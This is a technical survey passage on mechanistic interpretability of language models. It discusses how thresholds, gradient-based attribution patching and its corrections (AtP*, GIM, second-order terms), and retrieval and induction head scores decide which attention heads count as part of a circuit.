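These thresholds apply to the combined effect of the set, so the number of heads can vary with the behaviour. A top-five rule would have kept four unnecessary heads in the first case and far too few in the second. With the Cs first, removal rose from 0.598 with eight heads to 0.655 with twelve, and was still rising when the search had no more heads to add. The failure flag is useful here because it shows that a third of the count effect is unaccounted for.

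It's less clear that the joint search found better heads. Li and colleagues compared each set with the same number of heads ranked by how much their direct effects changed. In the three orderings that needed more than one head, the joint search did better by 0.08 to 0.11 on recovery but worse by 0.02 to 0.05 on removal. The simple ranking met both thresholds in the same three orderings as the joint search and failed in the same one. The two methods differed in both the scores they targeted and how they searched, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the benefit of the greedy search on its own.

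A greedy search can also go wrong because adding a head sometimes makes a set worse. In tests of every combination within pools of eight heads, between 17% and 31% of the possible additions lowered the combined score. The usual mathematical guarantee for greedy searches requires that additions never lower the score, so it doesn't apply here.

In principle, the joint steps should help find backup heads. Once the main heads are in the set, each removal test ablates them along with the next candidate, much as conditional co-ablation does. But a backup reaches that stage only if it passes both of the earlier cut-offs, which use scores from the intact model. A fully dormant backup would score no better on these than an irrelevant head, so the search could discard it before ablating the heads whose removal would activate it.

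## Gradient estimates that misplace heads near the threshold

Activation patching needs a separate model run for every component it tests, which becomes impractical when the components are small. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla reading a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component. Patching them all would take that many runs for a single pair of prompts.

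For large models, researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. An important component can already fall below the threshold because its effect is small when tested alone, as with the backed-up heads described earlier. With gradients, it can also fall below because the estimate of its effect is wrong.

### The first-order estimate

The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the performance measure M changes as a component's output changes. If a is the component's output on the clean prompt and a′ its output on the corrupted one, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

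M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

so the noising score is roughly

M(a) − M(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇M(a)

The estimate is the change in a component's activation, between a and a′, times the gradient. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges and pruned those with the lowest scores.

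The estimate is exact only if M is linear between a and a′. In an invented example, a head splits its attention between two tokens, one of which carries the answer. Its attention weight on that token is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the gap between the two attention scores. M is 4σ(x).

| Prompt | x | Attention weight | M | Slope of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 0.998 | 3.99 | 0.0099 |
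| Corrupted | −2 | 0.119 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Patching x lowers M by 3.51, but the gradient estimate is only 8 × 0.0099 = 0.08, because the attention weight on the clean prompt is almost at its maximum and the curve is nearly flat there. A threshold of 0.20 would therefore exclude a component responsible for most of the answer.

The denoising estimate uses the gradient at the corrupted end, where the curve is steeper, and gives 8 × 0.42 = 3.36. The true noising and denoising scores are identical in this example, so the gap between the two estimates is entirely estimation error. Two gradient rankings may therefore disagree because of poor estimation, an interaction with the rest of the model, or both.

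### AtP*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then patched the highest-ranked ones exactly. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates here, because exact patching corrects an overestimate but is never applied to a component that ranks too low. They found two common causes of underestimates in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

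One source of error is saturated attention, as in the example above. The improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly when a query or key changes and uses the gradient only for later steps. In the example, the weight falls by 0.878 and M changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the estimate becomes 3.51, which equals the true effect. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

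The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises M by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 7%, the estimated total is 3 − 2.996 = 0.004, one-fiftieth of the true effect.

AtP* breaks up the cancellation by computing the gradients once per layer, each time blocking whatever flows back through that layer's output. The score for a model with L layers is

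Score = Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked| / (L − 1)

In a 12-layer model, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that cancels its effect gives 3, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.004. The score is 3.04/11 = 0.28, so the neuron passes a threshold of 0.20. The score overestimates the true effect of 0.2, but an exact test can correct that afterwards.

The evidence from Pythia-12B partly supports this explanation. Blocking layers this way greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that Kramár and colleagues highlighted. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so there was a lot of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it must have ranked too low for some other reason.

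Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt, so blocking layers is less useful when researchers average over many prompts. In that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the attention fix for attention heads.

The AtP* paper also describes a way to check for components that the method still misses. The check patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This comparison gives an upper limit on the effect AtP* could have missed, assuming that the effects in a subset roughly add up. That assumption is unsafe for components that compensate for one another.

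### GIM: self-repair inside the softmax

Attention can repair itself within a single head. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so lowering one token's score moves its weight to other tokens. If one of those tokens carries the same information, the head's output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this also makes the gradient nearly vanish.

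Suppose two tokens each have a value of 1 and an attention score of 5, while a third has a value of 0 and an attention score of 0.

| Attention scores | Attention weights | Head's output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.9966 | |
| −5, 5, 0 | 0.000, 0.993, 0.007 | 0.9933 | 0.0033 |
| −5, −5, 0 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | 0.0133 | 0.9833 |

Lowering one of the first two scores has almost no effect, because the other token takes over. Lowering both removes nearly the whole output.

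The gradient for the score of token j is

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a token's attention weight and g is how much M changes per unit of that weight. The first two tokens have the same g, so they cancel in the sum. Only the third token is left, and its weight is 0.003. If M is the head's output, the gradient is 0.0017, and the estimated effect of lowering one score by 10 is 0.017. That is five times the true single-score effect, but both numbers are tiny compared with the joint effect of 0.98.

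This matters for earlier heads because they supply the queries and keys from which a later head computes its attention scores. If the later head's softmax compensates for the change, an earlier head that influences where the later head attends will look unimportant.

To approximate what happens when several scores change at once, Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the attention weights. At the temperature they used, 2, the third token's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039 and the gradient becomes several times larger, though it still falls well short of the joint effect in this example.

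GIM also holds the normalisation divisor fixed, which removes the LayerNorm repair that Rushing and Nanda described, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key.

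On the MIB benchmark, GIM's average faithfulness score was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. GIM and that earlier method did about equally well on the benchmark's other measure, which uses the absolute sizes of the scores. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones.

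The softmax correction probably isn't the main reason for these gains. In a related test on yes-or-no questions, Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn and measured how much the model relied on the input tokens that the method ranked highest. For Gemma-2-2B, this measure fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction, to 0.37 without the fixed divisor and to 0.09 without the halving. In the other four models, removing the softmax correction lowered it by at most 0.01. These results are for input tokens, so the relative importance of the three parts could be different for heads.

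### Layer-wise errors in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a cruder score, the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. Researchers often use this score to decide which parts of a network to prune. It doesn't account for how far an activation moves between two prompts, so the results don't directly measure the error of attribution patching.

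Ye trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had 16 heads and four MLP layers. On reversal, the rank correlation between the gradient score and the accuracy lost under mean ablation averaged 0.72. On sorting, it averaged only 0.27, and in one of the ten models it was −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

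On sorting, the gradient ranked many second-layer heads too high and many last-layer heads too low compared with their ablation effects. The average gradient was about three times as large in the second layer as in the last. A single threshold for the whole model therefore favours earlier heads. Ranking heads within each layer would at least remove that bias.

Ye then removed the overvalued components together. Sorting accuracy fell by 43.8 percentage points, 14 times the average loss of 3.1 points from removing one alone. That ratio exaggerates the interaction, because the natural comparison is with the sum of the separate losses. The ten models had an average of 3.5 overvalued heads each, 35 in total. If the joint test removed all of these and nothing else, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that.

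The size of the interaction also varied a lot between models. In one, removing single components lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14. In another, removing single components slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

These results make "overvalued" a doubtful label. On sorting, removing the two most overvalued components reduced performance by 25.4 points, while removing the two most undervalued ones reduced it by 13.9. The components with high gradient scores mattered as a group, which the single-ablation scores that Ye used as ground truth did not show. The labels worked better on reversal, where the losses were 10.1 points for the overvalued pair and 36.4 for the undervalued pair.

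### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, went back to attribution patching itself and added the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the component's output changes. Calculating all of H would take a lot of computation, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass.

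The second derivatives have to cover all the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole later computation was 2 to 66 times that at the patched component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the local curvature made the estimates worse.

They also use the new term to judge whether the original estimate is trustworthy:

Reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|

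A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the saturated example, the first-order estimate is 0.08 and the second-order term adds 0.31, so the score is about 4. The corrected estimate of 0.39 is still far below the true effect of 3.51, because the curve bends much more sharply further along. Splitting the change into four equal steps and correcting each one gives 3.80.

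Zhang and Wang tested both versions on real models. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
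| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The correction works well for the first two models, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, the estimates remain poor even with five steps.

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is an example of how such errors affect which heads are selected. It is a previous-token head in the published IOI circuit, but Zhang and Wang, who write it as L4H11, call it a duplicate-token head.

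| Method | Score of head 4.11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7th |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27th |
| Second-order correction | 0.404 | 12th |

A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching would miss this one, which ranks 27th. It is one of the most important heads, and the only one in the top 26 by exact patching that the selection leaves out. With the correction, the two selections match completely.

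The reliability score for head 4.11 is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging an estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of all estimates, including 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so a researcher would correct many components that didn't need it. This is another per-component threshold that trades off precision against recall.

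### Learning from a few exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched a small sample of components exactly and used the errors they found to correct the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, many of the errors had the same sign, so the researchers shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their computing budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

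For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the whole budget on the largest estimates. But both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding a constant to a set of estimates also can't change their signed order. It could move a component across an absolute threshold, but in a top-k selection it would mainly affect how unmeasured components rank against measured ones.

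A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. The corrections didn't clearly help find the ten most important heads in either case. More accurate scores don't necessarily improve the selection, because most of the gain in accuracy may be in components far from the cut-off.

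### A poor estimate or a misleading effect

All of these corrections can help when attribution patching gets a single-component effect wrong, as with head 4.11, which scores high under exact patching but not under the gradient estimate. A better estimate doesn't help when the exact effect is itself misleading. Even a perfect estimate of an IOI name mover's single-ablation effect would be low, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the lost effect when only one name mover is removed.

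A more accurate estimate can even remove an important head from the list. Suppose a head outputs a, which is normally 1, and its backup outputs the larger of 0 and 1 − 2a. M is the sum of the two outputs. In the intact model, the head outputs 1 and the backup outputs 0. Setting a to 0 swaps these values and leaves M at 1, so the exact ablation effect is zero.

The gradient in the intact model is 1, because the backup doesn't respond to small changes in a. Attribution patching gives the head a score of 1, which reflects the head's normal contribution. The curve has no bend at that point, so the reliability score is 0 and doesn't flag the estimate. Exact patching would give the head a score of 0, which is below any positive threshold. Most of the real backups tested so far respond more gradually, so the gradient would usually reflect some of the compensation.

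Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that treating activation patching as ground truth can hide components whose loss the model compensates for. They suggest blocking layers in AtP* may recover some of them. In the earlier example, if the later layer cancelled the neuron's whole direct effect of 3, the true total would be zero, but AtP* would still give a score of 3/11, or about 0.27. The neuron would then pass the filter, but the exact test that follows would discard it.

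GIM deliberately departs from single-component effects, so it is hard to judge against them. Zhang and Wang compared its scores with exact patching of individual heads and found larger errors than for ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know what one head does alone, but it is little evidence of how well GIM estimates joint effects. Edin and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the question. They also assume that a change affects all the interacting attention scores, which won't always be true.

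GIM's softmax correction handles tokens that replace one another inside a head, but the IOI backups are separate heads. AtP* ranked those backup heads well only when Gong and colleagues compared its scores with and without the name movers.

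## Thresholds for retrieval and induction heads across models

Researchers also use thresholds to label heads as "retrieval heads" or "induction heads", and others may then rely on these labels without repeating the test. This works only if the same cut-off finds the same kind of head in different models, and if removing the labelled heads damages the behaviour they are named for.

### Retrieval heads and the 0.1 threshold

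In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must answer a question about a short sentence (the needle) hidden in unrelated text. One needle was a recommendation that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

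By their definition, a head copies a needle token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token in its answer. The head's score on one test is

Retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions in the text. They count a head as a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

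In the final version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe 0.1 as the minimum activity a head needs to count as specialised for retrieval. They did not derive the value from ablations. They interpret it as copying in at least 10% of tests, but a head could average 0.1 by copying the whole needle in one test out of ten or a tenth of the needle in every test.

The threshold selects between 3% and 6% of heads in each model tested. Between 45% and 73% of heads score exactly zero, and fewer than 1% score above 0.5. Head scores in a base model correlate at 0.84 to 0.91 with scores in versions of it that were trained further. Correlations between model families are close to zero, as expected, because head numbers are arbitrary labels.

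The ablations support the ranking. When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, it scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered every tested model's score below 50. But these tests compare the highest-scoring heads with random ones, so they don't show whether a head scoring just above 0.1 matters more than one scoring just below it.

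The weaker retrieval heads seem to matter. When only the strongest heads were masked, models often recalled part of the needle, such as the park but not the sandwich. Wu and colleagues concluded that the remaining heads partly compensate, each retrieving a piece of the sentence. A stricter threshold of 0.5 would exclude most of these heads.

### Scoring what a head writes

The copying rule was still in use in 2026, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance*. It can only detect heads that attend to the word the model is about to write. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied questions where the attended word and the written word often differ. Suppose the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", because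 earlier layers can carry information about Yuki to that position.

Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's direct effect according to where the head reads. In the notation used earlier, the contribution from position j is

φⱼ = Aⱼ (w_y · W_O vⱼ)

where Aⱼ is the attention to that position and the part in brackets is how far the information read there raises the answer's logit, ignoring the final rescaling. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A score based on attention prefers the first head, and LOCOS prefers the second.

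The full score compares the needle with the rest of the text:

Score = Σ φⱼ over the needle − n/(N − n) × Σ φⱼ over all other positions

Here n is the length of the needle and N the length of the whole text. As an illustration, if a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, those other tokens average 0.23 per 12 tokens, and the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction removes contributions that a head makes everywhere, such as a general preference for common words. Gema and colleagues average the score over the answer tokens in all the tests the model passes.

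On these non-literal questions, the best head's copying score fell from 0.97 to 0.03. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep no heads, even though the model can still answer some of the questions. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the copying score also ranks the heads badly. The table shows Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, after Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads on each list. The intact model scored 0.401.

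| Heads ranked by | Top 5 disabled | Top 50 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score on literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score on non-literal questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Gema and colleagues disabled a head by averaging its query instead of its output, so where the head attends no longer depends on the question. Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

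Unlike the copying score, LOCOS measures output and compares the needle with the rest of the text. Gema and colleagues separated the two differences by making the same comparison with attention alone. Disabling 50 heads chosen this way lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so the comparison accounts for about half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying score in that model. The attention version and LOCOS did about equally well in two of the other five models. In Gemma-3-27B the attention version did better, lowering the score to 0.118 with 20 heads disabled, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

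The test of LOCOS may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit and removing them is bound to lower it. To answer this objection, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. But their derivation shows that a head can also score negative by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit, as copy-suppression heads do. Removing such heads shouldn't hurt performance, so the control is weaker evidence against circularity than it seems.

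Tasks that don't need retrieval provide better evidence. Disabling the LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal levels. The heads also matter for other long-text tasks, though not always more than the heads from the older score. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 LOCOS heads cut accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. In both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the copying heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

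The LOCOS ranking agrees poorly with single-head patching. Gema and colleagues restored one head at a time in a run without a usable needle, and only two of the ten best heads in Qwen3-8B and three of the ten best in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They recommend treating the LOCOS heads as jointly rather than individually important. Some disagreement is expected because LOCOS measures direct effects and the patching test measures denoising effects.

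LOCOS does not provide a cut-off to replace 0.1 either. When Gema and colleagues recalculated the scores for Gemma-3-27B with a learned correction for later layers, the high-scoring heads stayed mostly in the same layers, but the scores changed by a factor of about 100. An absolute threshold set for one version of the scores would not work for the other.

### Two thresholds for induction heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, combines a ranking, a filter and an ablation to find induction heads and similar types. The ranking looks for heads whose output depends on the content of the prompt. For each head, Xu collects the outputs on many prompts and calculates how many directions they spread over:

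PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

Each σ is a singular value, which measures how strongly the outputs vary along one direction. PR is 1 if the outputs all lie along one direction and 20 if they spread evenly over 20 directions. Xu sums PR − 1 across training checkpoints, so a head ranks high if its outputs vary along many directions for much of training.

This ranking finds specialised heads without identifying their jobs, so Xu then filters them by attention pattern. For induction heads, the target is the token after the earlier copy of the current one, and a head's selectivity is

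Selectivity = attention to the target position / average attention to another position

The paper's formula divides by a fixed, uniform share of attention, which would limit selectivity to 255 on the 256-token test sequences. Some of the reported values are in the millions, so the calculations must use the head's actual attention to other positions.

Xu recommends thresholds of 2 times for recall and 50 times for precision. On a 256-token sequence, a head reaches 2 times with about 0.8% of its attention on the target and 50 times with about 16%. On a 1,024-token sequence, 5% is enough for 50 times. The same threshold is therefore easier to pass on longer texts.

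The lower threshold, a selectivity of 2, is a first filter that leaves 21% to 38% of heads for further testing. Xu set it above the level that about 1% of random target positions exceed, and notes that it keeps every head with a selectivity of at least 10. Any threshold below 10 would do the same, so this doesn't measure how many causally important heads the filter removes.

The threshold of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where 11 of 384 heads passed. Removing all 11 lowered the model's accuracy on induction from 3.7% to zero. Only three of them were among the top 30 in the spectral ranking, so filtering only those 30 would have missed the other eight. Xu therefore applies the attention filter to every head in larger models, so the spectral ranking plays little part in the selection.

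Xu then tested the threshold on three models with about a billion active parameters. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Heads kept at 50 times | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy after removing them | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Best threshold | 10 to 30 times | 100 times | 30 to 50 times |
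| Heads kept at the best threshold | 11 to 6 | 2 | 4 |

By this measure, a threshold of 50 times works reasonably well in every model, although it leaves out at least three useful heads in Pythia 1B and includes one unnecessary head in OLMo 1B. The evidence for these differences between models is weak. Of the 2,000 test sequences, Pythia 1B got 81 right before the ablation and five afterwards, so lowering its threshold to 10 times removes only five more correct answers. OLMo 1B got only 20 right before ablation. Measuring log-probability could have shown further damage after accuracy reached zero.

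The comparison with random heads from the same layers also varies. In OLMoE, removing four random heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%. This drop was most of the effect of removing the four selected heads. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set matched to the 11 heads raised accuracy to 36%, and Xu could not find out why.

A smaller experiment suggests that a threshold of 50 times can be too strict. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, and the spectral ranking identified four heads in its first layer.

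| Heads removed | Selectivity for the code word | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 43 | 3.6 |
| 0.14 | 76 | 7.1 |
| 0.15 | 95 | 24.7 |
| All four | | 69.2 |

A threshold of 50 would drop two of the four heads, and a threshold of five points on single-head ablations would drop the same two. Yet removing all four together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so at least some of these heads compensate when others are removed. Xu didn't test the two most selective heads as a pair, so we can't tell how much the other two add.

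Xu trained this model six times from different random starting points, and the spectral ranking found different heads each time. A list of heads doesn't carry over even between models with the same design and training data, so researchers have to repeat the search for each model.

### The same pattern with different effects

A head's attention pattern may also be a poor indicator of its role in a more complicated task. A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), applied the same filters for four head types to the IOI task in the three larger models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the heads each filter selected.

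| Attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important attention pattern differs in each of the three models. Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia 1B, but removing them improves the other two models. Induction heads barely matter in any of the three, although they are important in GPT-2 small's circuit. A threshold may find heads with the same attention pattern in each model, but those heads may not do the same job in a given task.

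Xu labels the name-mover-like heads in Pythia 1B "correlates", meaning that they have the right pattern without causing the behaviour. That label seems too strong. Removing these heads alone raises accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowers it by 33, so removing both should lower it by about 26 if the effects added up. Removing both actually lowers it by 53, and the model then scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. The name-mover-like heads evidently help the model favour the right name once the S-inhibition heads are gone.

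### Combining several criteria

Since each score has different blind spots, researchers can require a head to pass several tests. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, did this for heads that retrieve a website's name or IP address from a short record in the prompt. They studied three Qwen and two Gemma models, with between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads each. Their procedure was as follows:

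1. Zero-ablate each head and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.
2. Patch the 50 heads with the largest effects in both directions, using a prompt with the same record but a different question.
3. Discard any head whose ablation hurts retrieval no more than it hurts three control tasks on average.
4. Keep the 20 remaining heads with the highest sum of noising and denoising scores.

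The control tasks are naming the website's category, giving the meaning of "IP" and answering a sum. Kadir and colleagues subtracted the control effect, as in Huang's comparison of copying with addition, but averaged it over the three tasks. A head passes if the difference is above zero. This rule excludes heads whose ablation harms all the tasks equally, but it is lenient. Suppose that ablating a head has an effect of 0.15 on retrieval, 0.30 on the category question and zero on the other two. The average control effect is 0.10, so the head passes with a difference of 0.05 even though ablating it affects the category question twice as much as retrieval.

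Kadir and colleagues checked the result with a greedy joint search. It shared only three to five heads with the original 20, partly because it stopped at ten heads or fewer. Removing the heads it selected did about as much damage as removing the original 20. This gives the result limited support, because the joint search chose from the 30 heads with the largest single-ablation effects, so neither method could find a head that scored low when removed alone.

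Measuring damage by log-probability may cause further problems, because some of the models were almost certain of the right answer, with a log-probability of about −0.0001. If there is only one serious rival, the right answer leads by about 9.2 logits, and reducing that lead by 2 would lower the log-probability by less than 0.001. When Kadir and colleagues patched their final selection of heads in Qwen3-8B as a group, noising had an effect of 0.000 and denoising an effect of 1.22. The ranking in such a model probably depends almost entirely on denoising. Measuring the logit difference would have shown whether removing the heads really has so little effect.

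To get that final selection, they also trained a simple classifier on each head's output and rejected heads whose classifier confused real retrieval with questions that only mentioned network terms. This left one to nine heads per model. They then trained a detector on these heads to recognise when a model is retrieving network information, and it was at least 99.5% accurate on new examples.

The detector was almost as accurate with the unfiltered 20 heads, but it also responded to every question that asked for an IP address when the prompt contained no record. The extra filter fixed this in all three Qwen models and in neither Gemma model. As with Xu's filters, the same sequence of thresholds selected heads with different properties in different model families, and this difference was visible only in an additional control, not in the accuracy.

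### Ten heads in small and large models

Using a fixed count of heads avoids choosing a score threshold for each model, but ten heads may account for most of a behaviour in one model and little of it in another. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this in 22 models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. The behaviour was the influence of a model's earlier answer on its next one. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how much this changed its answer to a different question about chess.

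Armstrong ranked the heads by attribution patching and tested the top ten on new examples, copying their outputs from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measuring what share of the total change this produced. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.44 |
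| 3 billion | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 |
| 14 billion | 0.61 |
| 32 billion | 0.58 |
| 72 billion | 0.28 |

A share above 1 means that the other heads partly cancel the effect of the top ten. In the two largest models, the top ten heads carried only 28% and 40% of the effect, with the higher figure from Llama-3.1-70B. Ten random heads carried at most 10% in every model.

The trend partly reflects the number of heads in each model. Ten heads are about 3% of the 336 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but 0.2% of the 5,120 in the largest. The ranking may also be less accurate in some models, since attribution patching only estimates each head's effect. A better ranking might find ten heads in the largest models that have a larger combined effect.

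Both model size and training affect the share of the effect that the top heads carry. The top ten heads carry 1.06 of the effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in the instruction-tuned version, which has the same number of heads. For Mistral-7B the figures are 1.24 and 0.52. A number of heads that works for a base model may therefore be too low after further training.

Researchers can instead select enough heads to reach a set share of the total score. *Multimodal Retrieval Heads in Long-Context Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.4% to 10.2% of heads hold half of the positive retrieval score, depending on the model. The heads in that study retrieve evidence from images as well as text, so the score measures attention to the evidence instead of copying. This kind of cut-off adjusts to the model, but the heads that hold half of the score don't necessarily produce half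 of the behaviour. To measure how much they contribute, researchers still have to ablate or patch them together, as Armstrong did.

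## When the important heads change with the prompt

Most of the thresholds described so far apply to a head's average score over many prompts. Suppose that ablating a head has an effect of 0.9 on one sentence template and no effect on another. If half the prompts use each template, the head's average is 0.45, the same as for a head with an effect of 0.45 on every prompt. A threshold of 0.5 would drop the head despite its effect on the first template, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep it for both templates, including the one where it has no effect.

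The average also depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included. If 80% came from the first template, the average would rise to 0.72 and the head would pass both thresholds, but if only 20% did, it would drop to 0.18 and the head would fail both.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and points out that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. Reporting it would help with sampling noise, but not with differences between templates. With 100 prompts split evenly between the two templates, the 95% confidence interval for the head's average runs from about 0.36 to 0.54. With 1,000 prompts, it narrows to between 0.42 and 0.48, but the average still describes neither template.

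### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid the average by building a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, looks for the reasons why each attention head attended where it did. Before the softmax, a head's attention score from position d to position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for each position. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits into many small pieces, each from one earlier component writing in one direction. The method then works backwards from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit:

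1. It takes an attention head and the two positions the head connects.
2. It estimates how much each piece contributes to the attention weight.
3. It removes the largest pieces one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold τ.
4. It adds the components that supplied those pieces to the circuit and repeats the process for any attention heads among them.

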